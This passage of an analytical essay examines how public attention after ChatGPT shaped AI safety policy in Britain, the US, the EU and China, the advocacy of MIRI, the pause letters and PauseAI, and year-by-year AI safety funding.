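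The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The EU and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that acknowledged a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, which would test such models.

No model clearly better than GPT-4 appeared in the ten weeks between the white paper and the announcement of the summit. The public argument did change a great deal, first with the pause letter and then with a statement on the risk of extinction, and Sunak met the people building the models. Technical evidence could also explain the delay if officials needed those weeks to understand GPT-4, though it would be odd for them to reach that understanding just as the warnings reached the front pages.

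Sunak's government never replaced the white paper with an AI bill. It spent a modest sum, appointed someone and invited other leaders to a meeting, all of which a prime minister can do quickly. Baumgartner and colleagues would expect this kind of action where friction is low.

### The United States

American politicians also began to react before GPT-4 was released. In January 2023 Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, introduced a resolution written by ChatGPT that called on the House to examine AI. In May Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of Google's parent company, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic at the White House.

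On 16 May a Senate subcommittee heard from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, Christina Montgomery of IBM and the researcher Gary Marcus. Its chairman, Richard Blumenthal, opened by playing remarks that ChatGPT had written, spoken by software that had cloned his voice from his speeches. Like several colleagues, Blumenthal said that Congress had acted too late on social media and should not repeat the mistake. Altman suggested creating an agency to license the most capable models.

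The political setting affected how senators responded to public attention. Those who felt they had failed on social media were readier to listen, and this had nothing to do with how capable GPT-4 was. Blumenthal's recording, however, did use the technology as evidence, in a form that anyone watching could judge.

In July seven companies voluntarily promised the White House that they would have outsiders test their models before release and would share information about risks. On 30 October Biden signed an executive order with some binding requirements. He used powers from the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require companies to tell the government when they were training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and to report the results of their safety tests. Two days later Harris announced an American AI safety institute.

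Personal experience, Kingdon's third kind of focusing event, seems to have played some part. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, said that the president had seen fake AI images of himself and his dog and had heard what voice cloning could do. The order also drew on earlier official work. In January 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which later housed the new institute, had published a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, two years after Congress asked for it.

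Congress passed no broad AI law. From September, Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer held closed forums with company heads, researchers and campaigners. According to the Federal Bar Association, both chambers produced long reports in 2024 to guide future legislation, including one by a Senate working group that May. By mid-2025 the race with China had become Congress's main concern about AI, according to R Street's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025).

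State legislatures did pass AI laws. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) puts the number at one in 2016 and 131 in 2024. Baumgartner and colleagues note that supporters of a cause that stalls in Washington can often take it to the states. It is unclear from these two totals how much of the increase came after ChatGPT, and many of the laws had nothing to do with chatbots or catastrophic risk.

### The European Union

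The EU is the best test of the three because its officials drafted versions of the same law both before and after ChatGPT. The European Commission based its 2021 proposal on the intended uses of AI systems, with strict duties for systems in "high-risk" areas such as hiring or credit scoring. A general-purpose system, such as a large language model, has no single intended use, so a model like GPT-3 largely fell outside the proposal. The table shows how the rules for general-purpose systems changed.

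| Text | Date | Rules for general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| Commission's proposal | April 2021 | No separate duties |
| Council's position | December 2022 | An adapted form of the high-risk rules for systems that customers might put to high-risk uses, with details to follow; exemption for providers that rule out all such uses |
| Parliament's position | June 2023 | Duties for every foundation model whatever its use, including risk reduction and registration; extra transparency for generative AI |
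| Political agreement | December 2023 | Documentation and copyright duties for all models, lighter for open-source ones; testing, risk reduction and incident reporting for models with "systemic risk" |

Technical developments and specialist advice changed the Council's version of the draft AI Act before ChatGPT could influence it. The Council, which represents the member states, adopted its position on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's launch, but national ambassadors had approved the text on 18 November. Tech Policy Press' *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* points out that the member states had by then accepted some duties for providers of general-purpose systems. The Future of Life Institute had been urging the EU since 2021 to cover such systems.

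ChatGPT then changed the scope of the law. In February 2023, a month before GPT-4, the two members of the European Parliament in charge of the bill proposed adding programs that write complex texts without human oversight to the high-risk list. *Lessons from GDPR for AI Policymaking* describes the dispute that followed, in which opponents called such programs "not risky at all". Parliament settled on separate duties for foundation models instead. Cullen International's *What rules for AI foundation models* (2023) reported that by June policymakers had turned from AI governance in general to generative AI.

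The Council's draft of the EU AI Act would have based a provider's duties on how customers might use its system, and the provider could have avoided those duties by forbidding high-risk uses. After ChatGPT's release, the negotiators attached duties to the model itself. They presumed systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, about the level that outsiders estimated for GPT-4. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter call the law a significant shift from reactive to proactive governance in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (2024), but doubt how well the EU can enforce it.

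The idea of regulating general-purpose AI therefore predated the surge of attention, although the stricter rules for the largest models followed it. GPT-4 may have contributed to those stricter rules, since it was released between the February proposal and Parliament's vote, and negotiators seem to have set the threshold with models of its size in mind.

### Prepared networks and company lobbying

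The main rival explanation is that organised groups moved officials and the public mattered little. Policy institutes such as the Centre for the Governance of AI had been training specialists and writing proposals for years. In October 2023 *Politico* reported that Open Philanthropy was paying, through another organisation, for AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. In December it reported that RAND, a think tank with Open Philanthropy funding, had helped to draft Biden's order. In Britain, people from the AI safety field joined the taskforce and so helped both to shape the policy and to carry it out.

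US controls on chip exports are the best evidence that such groups can succeed without the public. On 7 October 2022, almost eight weeks before ChatGPT was released, the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. Researchers at CSET had spent years studying such controls, and some had gone to work in the White House. This major decision about advanced AI had hardly any public campaign behind it. It was meant to limit a rival's military and technological power, and Schiff had found no sign that Congress followed the public on that subject. The specialists already had a problem, a proposal and agreement between the parties.

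AI safety also had specialists and proposals, but no comparable agreement that there was an urgent problem. The networks therefore explain the content of the 2023 measures much better than their timing. Biden's threshold of 10^26 operations was several times higher than outside estimates for GPT-4. It came from people who expected models to keep growing and wanted the government to be told about the next ones, not from the public's experience with chatbots. Part of the safety institutes' work had likewise been proposed earlier. OpenAI asked governments to measure AI capabilities in 2019, four years before the institutes were announced.

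The networks had also grown by 2023, and a larger group might eventually have succeeded without ChatGPT. But that growth was gradual, so it doesn't easily explain why two safety institutes came into being in the same week.

Lobbying by companies was different because companies wanted several things at once. *Why and how is the power of Big Tech increasing* (Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh, 2025) treats ChatGPT as a focusing event that gave large technology companies more power. It argues that these companies now influence all of Kingdon's streams, mainly to serve their own interests. A good deal of evidence supports this. The heads of a few companies met Sunak, Harris and the senators within a month, and the first American measures were voluntary promises by companies.

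Companies had also tried to influence AI rules before the public was paying attention. In September 2022 OpenAI sent EU officials a paper arguing that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. The Verge Today's *OpenAI lobbied EU AI Act artificial intelligence regulations* calls this lobbying largely successful, because the text that Parliament approved in June 2023 did not automatically classify general-purpose systems as high-risk. But some members of Parliament opposed the classification for their own reasons, so the text might have been the same without OpenAI's lobbying. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing the rules for foundation models with codes of conduct. France and Germany had promising AI companies to protect. The negotiators kept the rules but weakened some of the duties in them.

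Lobbying can thus explain why the rules were milder than they might have been, but it cannot easily explain why the EU added duties that companies were trying to avoid. Company influence also depended partly on public attention. After OpenAI built GPT-3 in 2020, no Senate committee invited Altman to explain how the government should regulate it. ChatGPT made him famous enough that senators wanted to hear from him, so part of the companies' apparent lobbying power in 2023 came from public attention.

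### How much depended on ready proposals

If Kingdon's account is right, attention should have led to action only where a proposal already existed. The European and American cases fit this reasonably well. The European Parliament could strengthen a bill already before it, and Biden had an old law and a new risk framework to build on. Congress gave the issue plenty of attention but had no agreed bill, and it produced reports rather than legislation.

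Britain fits this pattern less well. Its ready proposal was the white paper, which ministers had spent eight months developing, but Sunak made his name in AI policy with a global summit on AI safety, which had not been a government plan in March. A head of government can apparently improvise when the action is easy and needs no vote. Once he had decided, specialists were still needed to write the declaration and work out how to test a model.

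By 2023, researchers could offer to test models. Schiff suggests that officials before 2021 did little about ethical concerns partly because they had no feasible measures, and he quotes government standards experts who in 2019 were unsure whether there was enough science to write standards. Before GPT-4's release, ARC had tested whether the model could acquire resources and make copies of itself. A government that wanted to do something about dangerous models in 2023 could hire people who had already run such tests. The research that followed GPT-3 probably affected policy by giving officials something to do when they became interested.

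China began regulating generative AI before the public took it up. Neuillé (2025), in *"The Chicken Or The Egg" Of AI Regulation*, recounts that Chinese regulators issued rules on "deep synthesis", including labels for synthetic content, on 25 November 2022, five days before ChatGPT came out. The regulators soon found these rules inadequate for a technology that was spreading so fast, and new rules for generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023. AI was already on the regulators' agenda, but public attention and use seem to have made them return to it within months.

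Without ChatGPT, the EU would very probably still have passed an AI law with some duties for general-purpose systems, because its member states had already agreed to them. The United States would still have had its chip controls and voluntary risk framework, and Britain would probably have published its white paper. But little in the official record before 2023 suggests that a summit of 28 countries or a presidential order on the largest models would have come so soon.

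## How attention changed what people were willing to say and ask for

Many of the people who warned governments about extinction in 2023 had believed in the danger for years. Some had published their views but found few readers outside the AI safety field, while others had said nothing in public. ChatGPT could have prompted their warnings even if they learned nothing about AI from it, because they no longer expected others to laugh at them.

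### The smoke-filled room

In 2017 Yudkowsky published an essay arguing that there would never be a fire alarm for AGI. He meant that no result short of AGI itself would make it socially safe for everyone to treat AGI as imminent. He started from an experiment that the social psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968.

EBSCO's *Bystander intervention and social psychology* describes an experiment in which Columbia University students, who thought they had come for an interview, filled in a questionnaire in a waiting room. Smoke began to enter through a wall vent, and within four minutes there was enough to interfere with sight and breathing. Of the students who waited alone, 75 percent reported the smoke. Groups of three students reported it 38 percent of the time. When a student sat with two actors told to do nothing, only 10 percent reported it.

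If three people each had an independent 75 percent chance of reporting the smoke, at least one of them would report it about 98 percent of the time (1 − 0.25³). Someone reported it in only three of the eight groups of three, or 38 percent, though that figure is rough because there were so few groups.

Yudkowsky attributed the students' inaction to pluralistic ignorance, in which many people privately hold a view but stay silent because each thinks the others do not share it. To avoid looking panicky, each person acts calm while glancing at the others, who are doing the same. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, since most alarms are false, yet people leave the building when one rings. Yudkowsky inferred that the students had feared looking foolish and mistaken that fear for doubt about the fire. On his account, an alarm works by creating common knowledge, meaning that everyone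 knows it is time to leave and knows that everyone else knows.

But the students' own explanations suggest that those who stayed in their seats did not believe there was a fire. They told the researchers that the smoke was steam, smog, vapour from the air conditioning or even "truth gas". EBSCO distinguishes fear of embarrassment, which can keep someone quiet even when they believe there is a fire, from social influence, in which other people's calm convinces them that there is no emergency. It is similarly unclear which of the two kept people quiet about AI before 2023.

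### Why Yudkowsky expected no alarm for AI

People can always explain away an AI result. An impressive result may show only that the task was easier than anyone thought, which is how Yudkowsky interpreted Deep Blue's victory at chess. He thought AlphaGo had revealed more about AI and less about Go, but he admitted that others could argue the opposite. So no single result would persuade everyone, and nobody could assume that everyone else was persuaded.

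Yudkowsky also thought that experts' public forecasts reflected manners more than any model of progress. At one conference, a panel of famous researchers had mostly agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them for the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered, one naming emptying a dishwasher without breaking anything and the other scoring 80 or 90 percent on Winograd schemas. The Winograd forecast seems to have been right, since even GPT-2's record in early 2019 fell short of 80 percent. But Yudkowsky cared more about the silence, which he took as a sign that the panel had been saying what sounded sober. A more charitable explanation is that the researchers were more confident that AGI was far off than that AI would fail at any particular task within two years.

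Yudkowsky drew on articles by leading researchers to list three conditions under which they would accept that AGI was near. They would have to see how to build it with existing tools, find that their own work had stopped being difficult, or be deeply impressed by an AI system's intelligence, for example in conversation. He thought all three would come too late to be useful. For many people, ChatGPT came close to meeting the third condition.

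The essay allowed that, shortly before AGI arrived, it might become acceptable to say it was 10 or 15 years away. In 2023 prominent scientists and company heads said such things in public, though many others still disagreed. Either such statements became acceptable earlier than Yudkowsky expected, or AGI is close.

### Grace's reply

Katja Grace, the lead researcher at AI Impacts, which ran the surveys of machine-learning researchers, replied in "Beyond fire alarms" (2021). She accepted that shame about looking afraid makes people less cautious, but did not think that fire alarms remove it. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people who sat with calm actors stayed where they were even when an alarm rang too. In a 1979 fire at a Woolworths store in Britain, ten people died in the restaurant, where diners had apparently been reluctant to leave before they had finished or paid. These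 are anecdotes, but they are enough to show that an alarm does not reliably overcome a group's embarrassment.

Grace suspected that fire alarms mostly work by waking people up, making an unbearable noise, and giving a university or an employer a reason to order everyone out. They also give a nervous person something to point to besides her own judgement. She thought it was easier to say "have you seen GPT-3 though?" than to say that AI seems scary. Evidence like this can help one person a little without changing what everybody knows.

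Grace expected concern to grow gradually, as evidence accumulated and a few people risked embarrassment before the rest. Her examples included the hole in the ozone layer and research on recombinant DNA. In both cases, she thought, a small group worried first and others joined after investigation and argument, with no single moment of agreement. Yudkowsky's essay could make a reader feel that the only choices were to act at once or wait forever. Grace advised people to watch the evidence and correct for their own reluctance to seem afraid.

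She also predicted that the closest thing to an alarm would probably be a change in the social situation, because developments in AI always worry some people and not others, and so are less likely to create common knowledge. She thought Stephen Hawking's warning about AI was arguably more like a fire alarm than AlphaGo was, because someone else had taken responsibility for the judgement. Two years later, campaigners tried to produce this kind of event.

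### MIRI before and after ChatGPT

MIRI's leaders never hid their fears, so its change of strategy is a good test of whether attention matters to people who already speak freely. By late 2021, Yudkowsky was writing that he saw no way out "through hard work alone". On 1 April 2022 he published a post presenting "death with dignity" as MIRI's new strategy. A colleague explained that the title was partly an April Fool's joke but the despair was genuine.

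Jeffrey Ladish, in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, summarised the argument that alignment, the task of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, is extremely hard and that nobody has a plan that could plausibly work. The argument concludes that people should try to raise the log odds of survival, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that humanity survives. Going from 1 chance in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 raises the log odds by almost as much as going from 1 in 100 to 2 in 100, so a small improvement is worth making even if failure remains likely. Ladish objected mainly to the talk of dying, which he found depressing and demotivating. He proposed "play to your outs" instead, where outs are the cards that can still win a losing hand.

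In 2021 and 2022 MIRI looked for better plans, supported some smaller research projects and argued with other specialists, but it did not start a public campaign. It wanted more candid conversation, mainly among people who already worked on the problem.

At the start of 2024, MIRI's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. MIRI now wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI that is smarter than people. Bourgon wrote that events such as ChatGPT's release seemed to have shifted the Overton window, the range of proposals that people can discuss in public without seeming absurd or extreme.

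Part of his reasoning was that MIRI had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had also impressed some of its staff more than they expected, which made it more plausible that dangerous AI would need few new ideas.

His other reasons concerned opportunity, since the public and policymakers had taken arguments about extinction more seriously than MIRI had predicted. Yudkowsky gave a podcast interview in February 2023, and his March article for *TIME* was the magazine's most-viewed page for a week. Well-known scientists had begun to speak out. Chuck Schumer opened a Senate forum in December 2023 by asking attendees for their probability of doom. Harlan Stewart, a new member of MIRI's communications team, gave the same two reasons for the change: less hope for alignment and more hope for agreements between governments.

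The dates suggest that MIRI turned to the public because people had become willing to listen. It had given up on its main research programme by December 2020 and was close to despair by April 2022, but it made the change only after the public had shown an interest. Bourgon wrote that the obstacles to an international halt had once seemed so great that MIRI placed much more hope in alignment. The pessimism was still necessary, since an institute that expected to solve alignment would have had less reason to leave research. GPT-4 added to that pessimism at about the same time as the public became interested, so technical evidence may also have contributed to the decision.

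MIRI also learned about its audience by trying to reach it. The response to Yudkowsky's interview and article was one of the reasons for its new strategy. If he had published a similar article in 2021 and nobody had read it, MIRI would have had good evidence against a campaign. It did not run that test, so it may have underestimated the public's interest for years.

In its May 2024 communications strategy, MIRI (2024) rejected advice to be more diplomatic and said it wanted to "shatter" the Overton window. It claimed that many people at other organisations agreed with it in private but watered down their message in public. It also believed that many people who knew about the risk had kept silent for years, and asked them to start by talking to their friends and families. The strategy applied Yudkowsky's theory of the smoke-filled room.

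MIRI's staffing plans and hiring suggest that its new strategy was a lasting change. According to MIRI, only two people worked on communications at the start of 2024, and expanding that team became a major aim. MIRI also began hiring for a team to work on the technical side of regulation. It did not need a surge of money to do this, as MIRI (2024) projected spending of $5.6 million for the year, near the bottom of its range for the previous five years.

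Not everyone at MIRI agreed with the order of priorities. In the announcement itself, one senior colleague argued that research was MIRI's greater strength in the longer run, and expected persuading laboratories and scientists to achieve more than regulation in the next one to three years. A reader predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence and would discourage people from doing technical work.

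### The two letters of 2023

The Future of Life Institute made a large public demand before MIRI did. Its open letter of March 2023, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause had to be public and verifiable. The German broadcaster DW reported that the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly.

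The Future of Life Institute soon tried to correct the impression that its open letter asked for more than a pause. Its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the letter did not call for a ban on all AI research or on products already on the market.

The signatories gave the laboratories' behaviour as their reason. They said recent months had seen an "out-of-control race" to build systems that not even their creators could understand or reliably control. They also quoted OpenAI's statement that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training new systems and to limit the growth of computing power. The signatories said that point had come. This let them base their demand on a company's own words, much as the nervous person in Grace's example points to an alarm.

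Public attention was not among the stated reasons, but ChatGPT's popularity had helped cause the race. The choice of GPT-4 as the limit, however, was a judgement about capability that nobody could have made before that model existed.

Yudkowsky did not sign the letter calling for a six-month pause because he thought it understated the danger and asked for too little. In *TIME*, he called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, enforced by international agreement. A journalist then asked about his article at a White House press briefing. The six-month pause, which would have sounded extreme a year earlier, was now the moderate option.

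On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement calling for the world to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI a priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, along with hundreds of scientists and public figures. None of the three had signed the pause letter, which would have required them to stop work. The new statement was much easier to sign because it didn't call for any particular action.

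The center wrote that people found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to create common knowledge of how many experts took those risks seriously. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, told the *New York Times* that many people in the industry had expressed such concerns only in private. The signatures were meant to serve as the kind of fire alarm Yudkowsky's essay had described. The organisers' account suggests that they believed in a hidden consensus, and the list of names suggests they were at least partly right, although some signatories had reached their opinion only that spring.

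### PauseAI

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in the spring of 2023 and put his job on hold to run it. The group wants an international agreement to stop the training of the most powerful general AI systems until developers can build them safely and under democratic control. It held its first protest that May outside Microsoft's offices in Brussels. Meindertsma said that safety research was falling behind progress in AI. He had been worried for years before he started the campaign, and said his concern began when he read Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which came out in 2014.

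Holly Elmore, who organised the American branch, noticed that a pause polled well after the March letter and asked AI safety experts in Berkeley about it. As she recalls in *Overton window shift amnesia*, they told her that a pause was all but impossible, technically and politically. They agreed that the public saw the danger but said that few people treated it as a priority. They also thought extinction was too weird a subject for a mass movement, and expected politicians to avoid it for the same reason.

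Elmore wrote that by June 2026 Americans ranked the danger of AI as a more important issue than abortion or guns, and that former senator and presidential candidate Mitt Romney had called extinction risk from AI the country's most urgent priority. As a campaigner, she has an interest in telling a story of rapid success, and her memory is the only record of what the Berkeley experts said. If she remembers correctly, the experts judged public opinion fairly well but badly underestimated how far the public's priorities could change.

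The experts' view matched the field's habits. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes an "inside game" in which people who worried about AI took jobs in laboratories, governments and think tanks. PauseAI's American branch instead accepts anyone who supports a pause, whatever their reason for disliking AI. Like the rest of PauseAI, it bars members from illegal activity. Elmore has said its protests were often very small because people who truly understand the issue tend not to like protesting.

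Critics in the field doubt that a larger movement would help. The writer Anton Leicht argued that it would push misguided proposals and link respectable organisations with protesters whom officials see as cranks. Cathy Rogers, a researcher at the nonprofit Social Change Lab, thought a radical group could help or harm its cause. Insulate Britain blocked major roads to campaign for home insulation and was unpopular. Social Change Lab nevertheless found that it drew attention to the issue and gave more moderate groups an opening. If AI campaigning works the same way, PauseAI could change policy by making smaller requests look reasonable, even if governments never agree to a pause.

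### Hinton and Bengio

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks, gave the warnings much of their authority. Both said they had changed their minds because of AI systems.

Hinton announced in May 2023 that he had left Google. He told the *New York Times* that he no longer thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more. In other interviews he described asking Google's PaLM to explain a joke he had made up. He had been telling people for years that AI would take a long time to be able to do this, but PaLM explained the joke clearly. He also noted that the largest language models had perhaps a trillion connections and the brain about 100 trillion, yet GPT-4 contained far more knowledge than any one person. He concluded that the models might have a better way of learning than the brain does. Many copies of a model can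 also share what each of them learns, which people cannot do.

This is strong testimony for technical evidence as a cause. Hinton had access to Google's models and did not need ChatGPT's fame to learn what they could do. But his account covers only his change of belief. He said he left Google so that he could talk about the dangers without considering the effect on the company, so he had felt some constraint while he worked there. Once he spoke, his audience was large in good part because of ChatGPT.

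Bengio said he changed his mind in the months after he began using ChatGPT. He then signed the pause letter, according to *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023), an announcement by Mila, the Quebec research institute he founded. That July, he told a Senate subcommittee that AI with human-level abilities, once thought to be decades or even centuries away, might arrive within a few years or decades.

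Bengio's case is harder to classify than Hinton's. He learned from a famous product what he could have learned from similar, less famous models earlier in 2022. He has admitted that he knew the arguments about catastrophe before 2023 and paid them too little attention, partly because researchers like to think well of their own work. He had not yet let himself form a belief, so he was not hiding one. Public attention seems to have made the evidence hard for him to avoid.

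### The dispute over Open Philanthropy's timelines

In 2025 Yudkowsky accused Open Philanthropy of publicly promoting long timelines and low estimates of risk in the years before ChatGPT, and of letting those views control its grants. His main examples were Cotra's 2020 forecast, which had a median of about 2050, and a report by Joe Carlsmith that put the risk of catastrophe from power-seeking AI at about 5 percent. He said the foundation's staff had told him in person that such views would decide whether MIRI got funding. He was unimpressed by internal dissent and wanted evidence that anyone with shorter timelines and greater fears had controlled substantial money, or had received the foundation's public backing, before ChatGPT.

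People who knew the foundation gave a different account. One wrote that many of its staff had expected advanced AI in less than 30 years and put the risk above 10 percent. It seemed to this person that most of its AI safety money had gone to work aimed at such cases, because staff thought they could do more good there. Another pointed out that advisers to Open Philanthropy had made unusually large returns by investing on the assumption that AI would progress faster than markets expected. Those investments are good evidence of what the advisers privately believed, though they were made with the advisers' own money and were not grants.

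Some people also suspected that Open Philanthropy believed in short timelines but waited to say so until they were respectable. About two months after ChatGPT's release, it published a report by its researcher Tom Davidson on AI "takeoff", meaning how quickly AI might go from doing some of the world's intellectual work to doing all of it. The report implied that this could happen fast. But an engineer who had worked on it said that the basic model and argument existed in a spreadsheet by December 2021. Davidson then spent a year adding features, answering criticism and checking the results, and the report was nearly final well before ChatGPT's release.

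This testimony rules out the idea that Open Philanthropy invented the argument in response to ChatGPT. It does not fully explain why a nearly final report did not appear until early 2023. Supporters replied that such reports usually took more than a year and ended with a slow round of expert review. That is plausible, and no evidence has emerged that anyone delayed the report for the sake of appearances. The foundation had also been willing to publish some awkward forecasts, such as Karnofsky's 20-year estimate in 2016.

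Another recollection gives better evidence of secrecy. A participant in the debate remembered a private talk in 2018, hosted by about two people whom Open Philanthropy worked with closely or treated as senior advisers. The hosts took short timelines seriously but insisted on confidentiality. They feared that if they spoke openly, others would conclude that AI was important to build and overlook the danger.

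The people in the smoke-filled room kept quiet out of embarrassment, even though they would have gained from speaking, while the hosts in 2018 kept quiet because they thought speaking would do harm. ChatGPT weakened the hosts' reason for silence, because by early 2023 every large technology company knew that AI was important and a warning could no longer reveal much. Attention can therefore lead people to voice a belief they had hidden, even if they weren't afraid of looking foolish.

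### Whether ChatGPT did the persuading

Some people in the field see 2023 as a victory for candour. In one discussion, a writer claimed that a large shift in the Overton window after ChatGPT had undone years of quiet influence in Washington, and cited this as an example of what a few brave people can do. A reader objected that ChatGPT was a public demonstration of what AI could do. If people changed their minds because they had seen a capable system, outspoken advocates deserve little of the credit.

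The objection is strong. Yudkowsky had been saying much the same thing just as bluntly for over a decade, and only a small audience had listened. The difference in the winter of 2022–23 was the technology that people could use. The claim that quiet influence had failed is also exaggerated. Transformer credits such influence with parts of Biden's executive order, Britain's safety institute and the EU's AI Act, though it notes that the Trump administration later revoked the order.

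But the demonstration cannot explain everything. Americans' concern about AI hardly changed in ChatGPT's first weeks and rose only over the following months, when GPT-4, the pause letter and many public warnings also came out. Users also drew their own conclusions from ChatGPT. Many worried about their jobs or cheating in schools, and few would have thought of extinction unless somebody had suggested it.

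The same reader conceded that the two letters would be better evidence for the advocates if much of the later debate turned out to depend on them. Even then, officials might have been privately worried and waiting for permission to say so, or they might have learned from the letters that many experts were worried. In the second case, officials would have spoken up because they had new information, not because they had found the courage to do so.

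### How to tell hidden belief from changed belief

Psychologists' standard method for detecting pluralistic ignorance is to ask people privately for their own view and then ask what they think others believe. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) describes the best-known example, by Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller. In their first study, 132 Princeton undergraduates rated how comfortable they and the average student were with drinking on campus, using an 11-point scale. They rated themselves less comfortable than the average student. Since the average student cannot be more comfortable than the students are on average, many of them must have misjudged the others.

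Nobody appears to have asked AI researchers both questions before and after ChatGPT, but surveys have asked one of them. Grace noted in 2021 that the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5 percent chance that advanced AI would destroy the world or do something equally bad. AI Impacts found the same median in its 2022 and 2023 surveys. Over that period, the researchers' timelines became shorter, and warnings of extinction became far more common.

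The typical researcher's private estimate of the risk did not change, while public talk about it changed enormously. This favours the explanation that researchers already held their views but had not voiced them, at least about whether a catastrophe is possible. Their forecasts of when AI would arrive did change, which favours the explanation that evidence changed their minds. The median can also stay the same while views at the extremes change. The people who sign letters are mostly at one extreme, so Hinton and Bengio could change their minds completely without affecting the median.

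The speed of the response is another clue. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) reviews studies in which researchers told people what others in their group privately thought, and behaviour changed rapidly. The economist Timur Kuran used the same logic to explain why regimes that seem secure can collapse suddenly once people discover how many others oppose them. If AI researchers were hiding their fears, a list of signatures should have led many more to speak up within weeks, even without a new model. The next wave of warnings should have followed the next strong model if researchers were responding to capability. This test is hard to apply to the spring of 2023 because GPT-4 and the two letters all came out within eleven weeks.

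Memory is a poor guide to what people used to believe. Elmore argues that people forget how they felt before the Overton window moved, because they remember only that they were more enlightened than average and interpret that by today's standards. Someone who now says he privately feared AI in 2019 may be right, or he may be projecting his present view backwards. Someone else may say he changed his mind when he had held the view silently for years, because a public change of mind makes a better story. More reliable evidence comes from private records made at the time, such as investments, grant memos, internal forecasts and dated spreadsheets like the one from December 2021.

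## How funding changed from year to year

Grants have recorded dates and amounts, so they are a better record of funders' decisions than memory. If ChatGPT caused a jump in AI safety funding, it should appear in 2023. Government funding did jump that year, but private grants had grown fastest before ChatGPT, were flat or falling in 2023, and did not rise sharply again until 2025.

### Annual totals since 2015

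Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025, has been the field's largest funder for most of the past decade. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, through their foundation Good Ventures.

The table gives amounts in millions of dollars. Most figures up to 2023 come from a 2026 compilation of grant records. A dash means only that there is no figure for that year, and government programmes appear in the year they were announced.

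| Year | Open Philanthropy's technical grants | Governance grants | Government programmes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1.2 | – | – |
| 2016 | 6.6 | – | – |
| 2017 | 43.2 (30 to OpenAI) | – | – |
| 2018 | – | 0.4 | – |
| 2019 | – | 55 to one think tank | – |
| 2020 | – | 1.5 | – |
| 2021 | 81.7 | 3.6, plus 38.9 to the same think tank | – |
| 2022 | 62.1 without evaluations | 10.3 | – |
| 2023 | 24.6 or 43.4 | 18.4 | About 135 |
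| 2024 | 28 to 50, or 168 with security and field-building | – | About 204 for 2024 and 2025 together |
| 2025 | 351 with security and field-building | – | Included above |
| 2026 | Over 1,000 expected, same scope | – | – |

Most of the 2017 jump in technical grants came from a single $30 million award to OpenAI. Without it, technical grants totaled $13.2 million, twice the 2016 total. They peaked in 2021, between the releases of GPT-3 in 2020 and ChatGPT in 2022.

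Open Philanthropy's funding for technical AI safety fell in 2023 on both available counts, though by different amounts. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* found $62.1 million in 2022 and $43.4 million in 2023, a drop of 30 percent, leaving out evaluations (tests of what models can do). The 2026 compilation has only $24.6 million for 2023. Different definitions probably explain much of the gap. The analysis counted every AI grant that was not for policy as technical, including training programmes and forecasting, and usually classified grants by name alone.

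McAleese estimated in *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* that Open Philanthropy spent about $46 million on AI safety of all kinds in 2023. The compilation's technical and governance figures add up to a similar amount, $43.0 million. Using the wider technical figure raises the total to $61.8 million, so the choice of definition changes the total by about as much as it fell from 2022 to 2023.

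The figures for 2024 are further apart. By October, Open Philanthropy's public database showed $28 million in technical grants, 68 percent of it for evaluations. The analysis projected $10.8 million for everything else over the full year, 83 percent less than in 2022. But in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, the foundation's chief executive, Berger (2025), put the year's commitments to technical research at roughly $50 million, of which about $25 million went to benchmarks. That left about $25 million for other technical research, more than twice the projection. Berger warned that the database was becoming less accurate because it generally left out money from donors other than Good Ventures. Those donors provided about 15 percent of what the organisation raised or directed that year. Much of the apparent collapse in technical funding came from relying on an incomplete database before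 the year had ended.

### How fast governance grants grew

Governance grants rose from $3.6 million in 2021 to $10.3 million in 2022, a factor of 2.9, and then to $18.4 million in 2023, a factor of 1.8. ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, near the end of the year with faster growth, and few funders could have found, assessed and approved a grant in response that December.

Percentage growth in 2023 was also slower than the earlier trend. Governance grants multiplied by about 26 between 2018 and 2022, or by about 2.3 a year on average. In dollars, however, grants grew more in 2023 ($8.1 million) than in 2022 ($6.7 million). A large percentage rise is easier from a small base, so neither measure is enough to tell whether ChatGPT made a difference.

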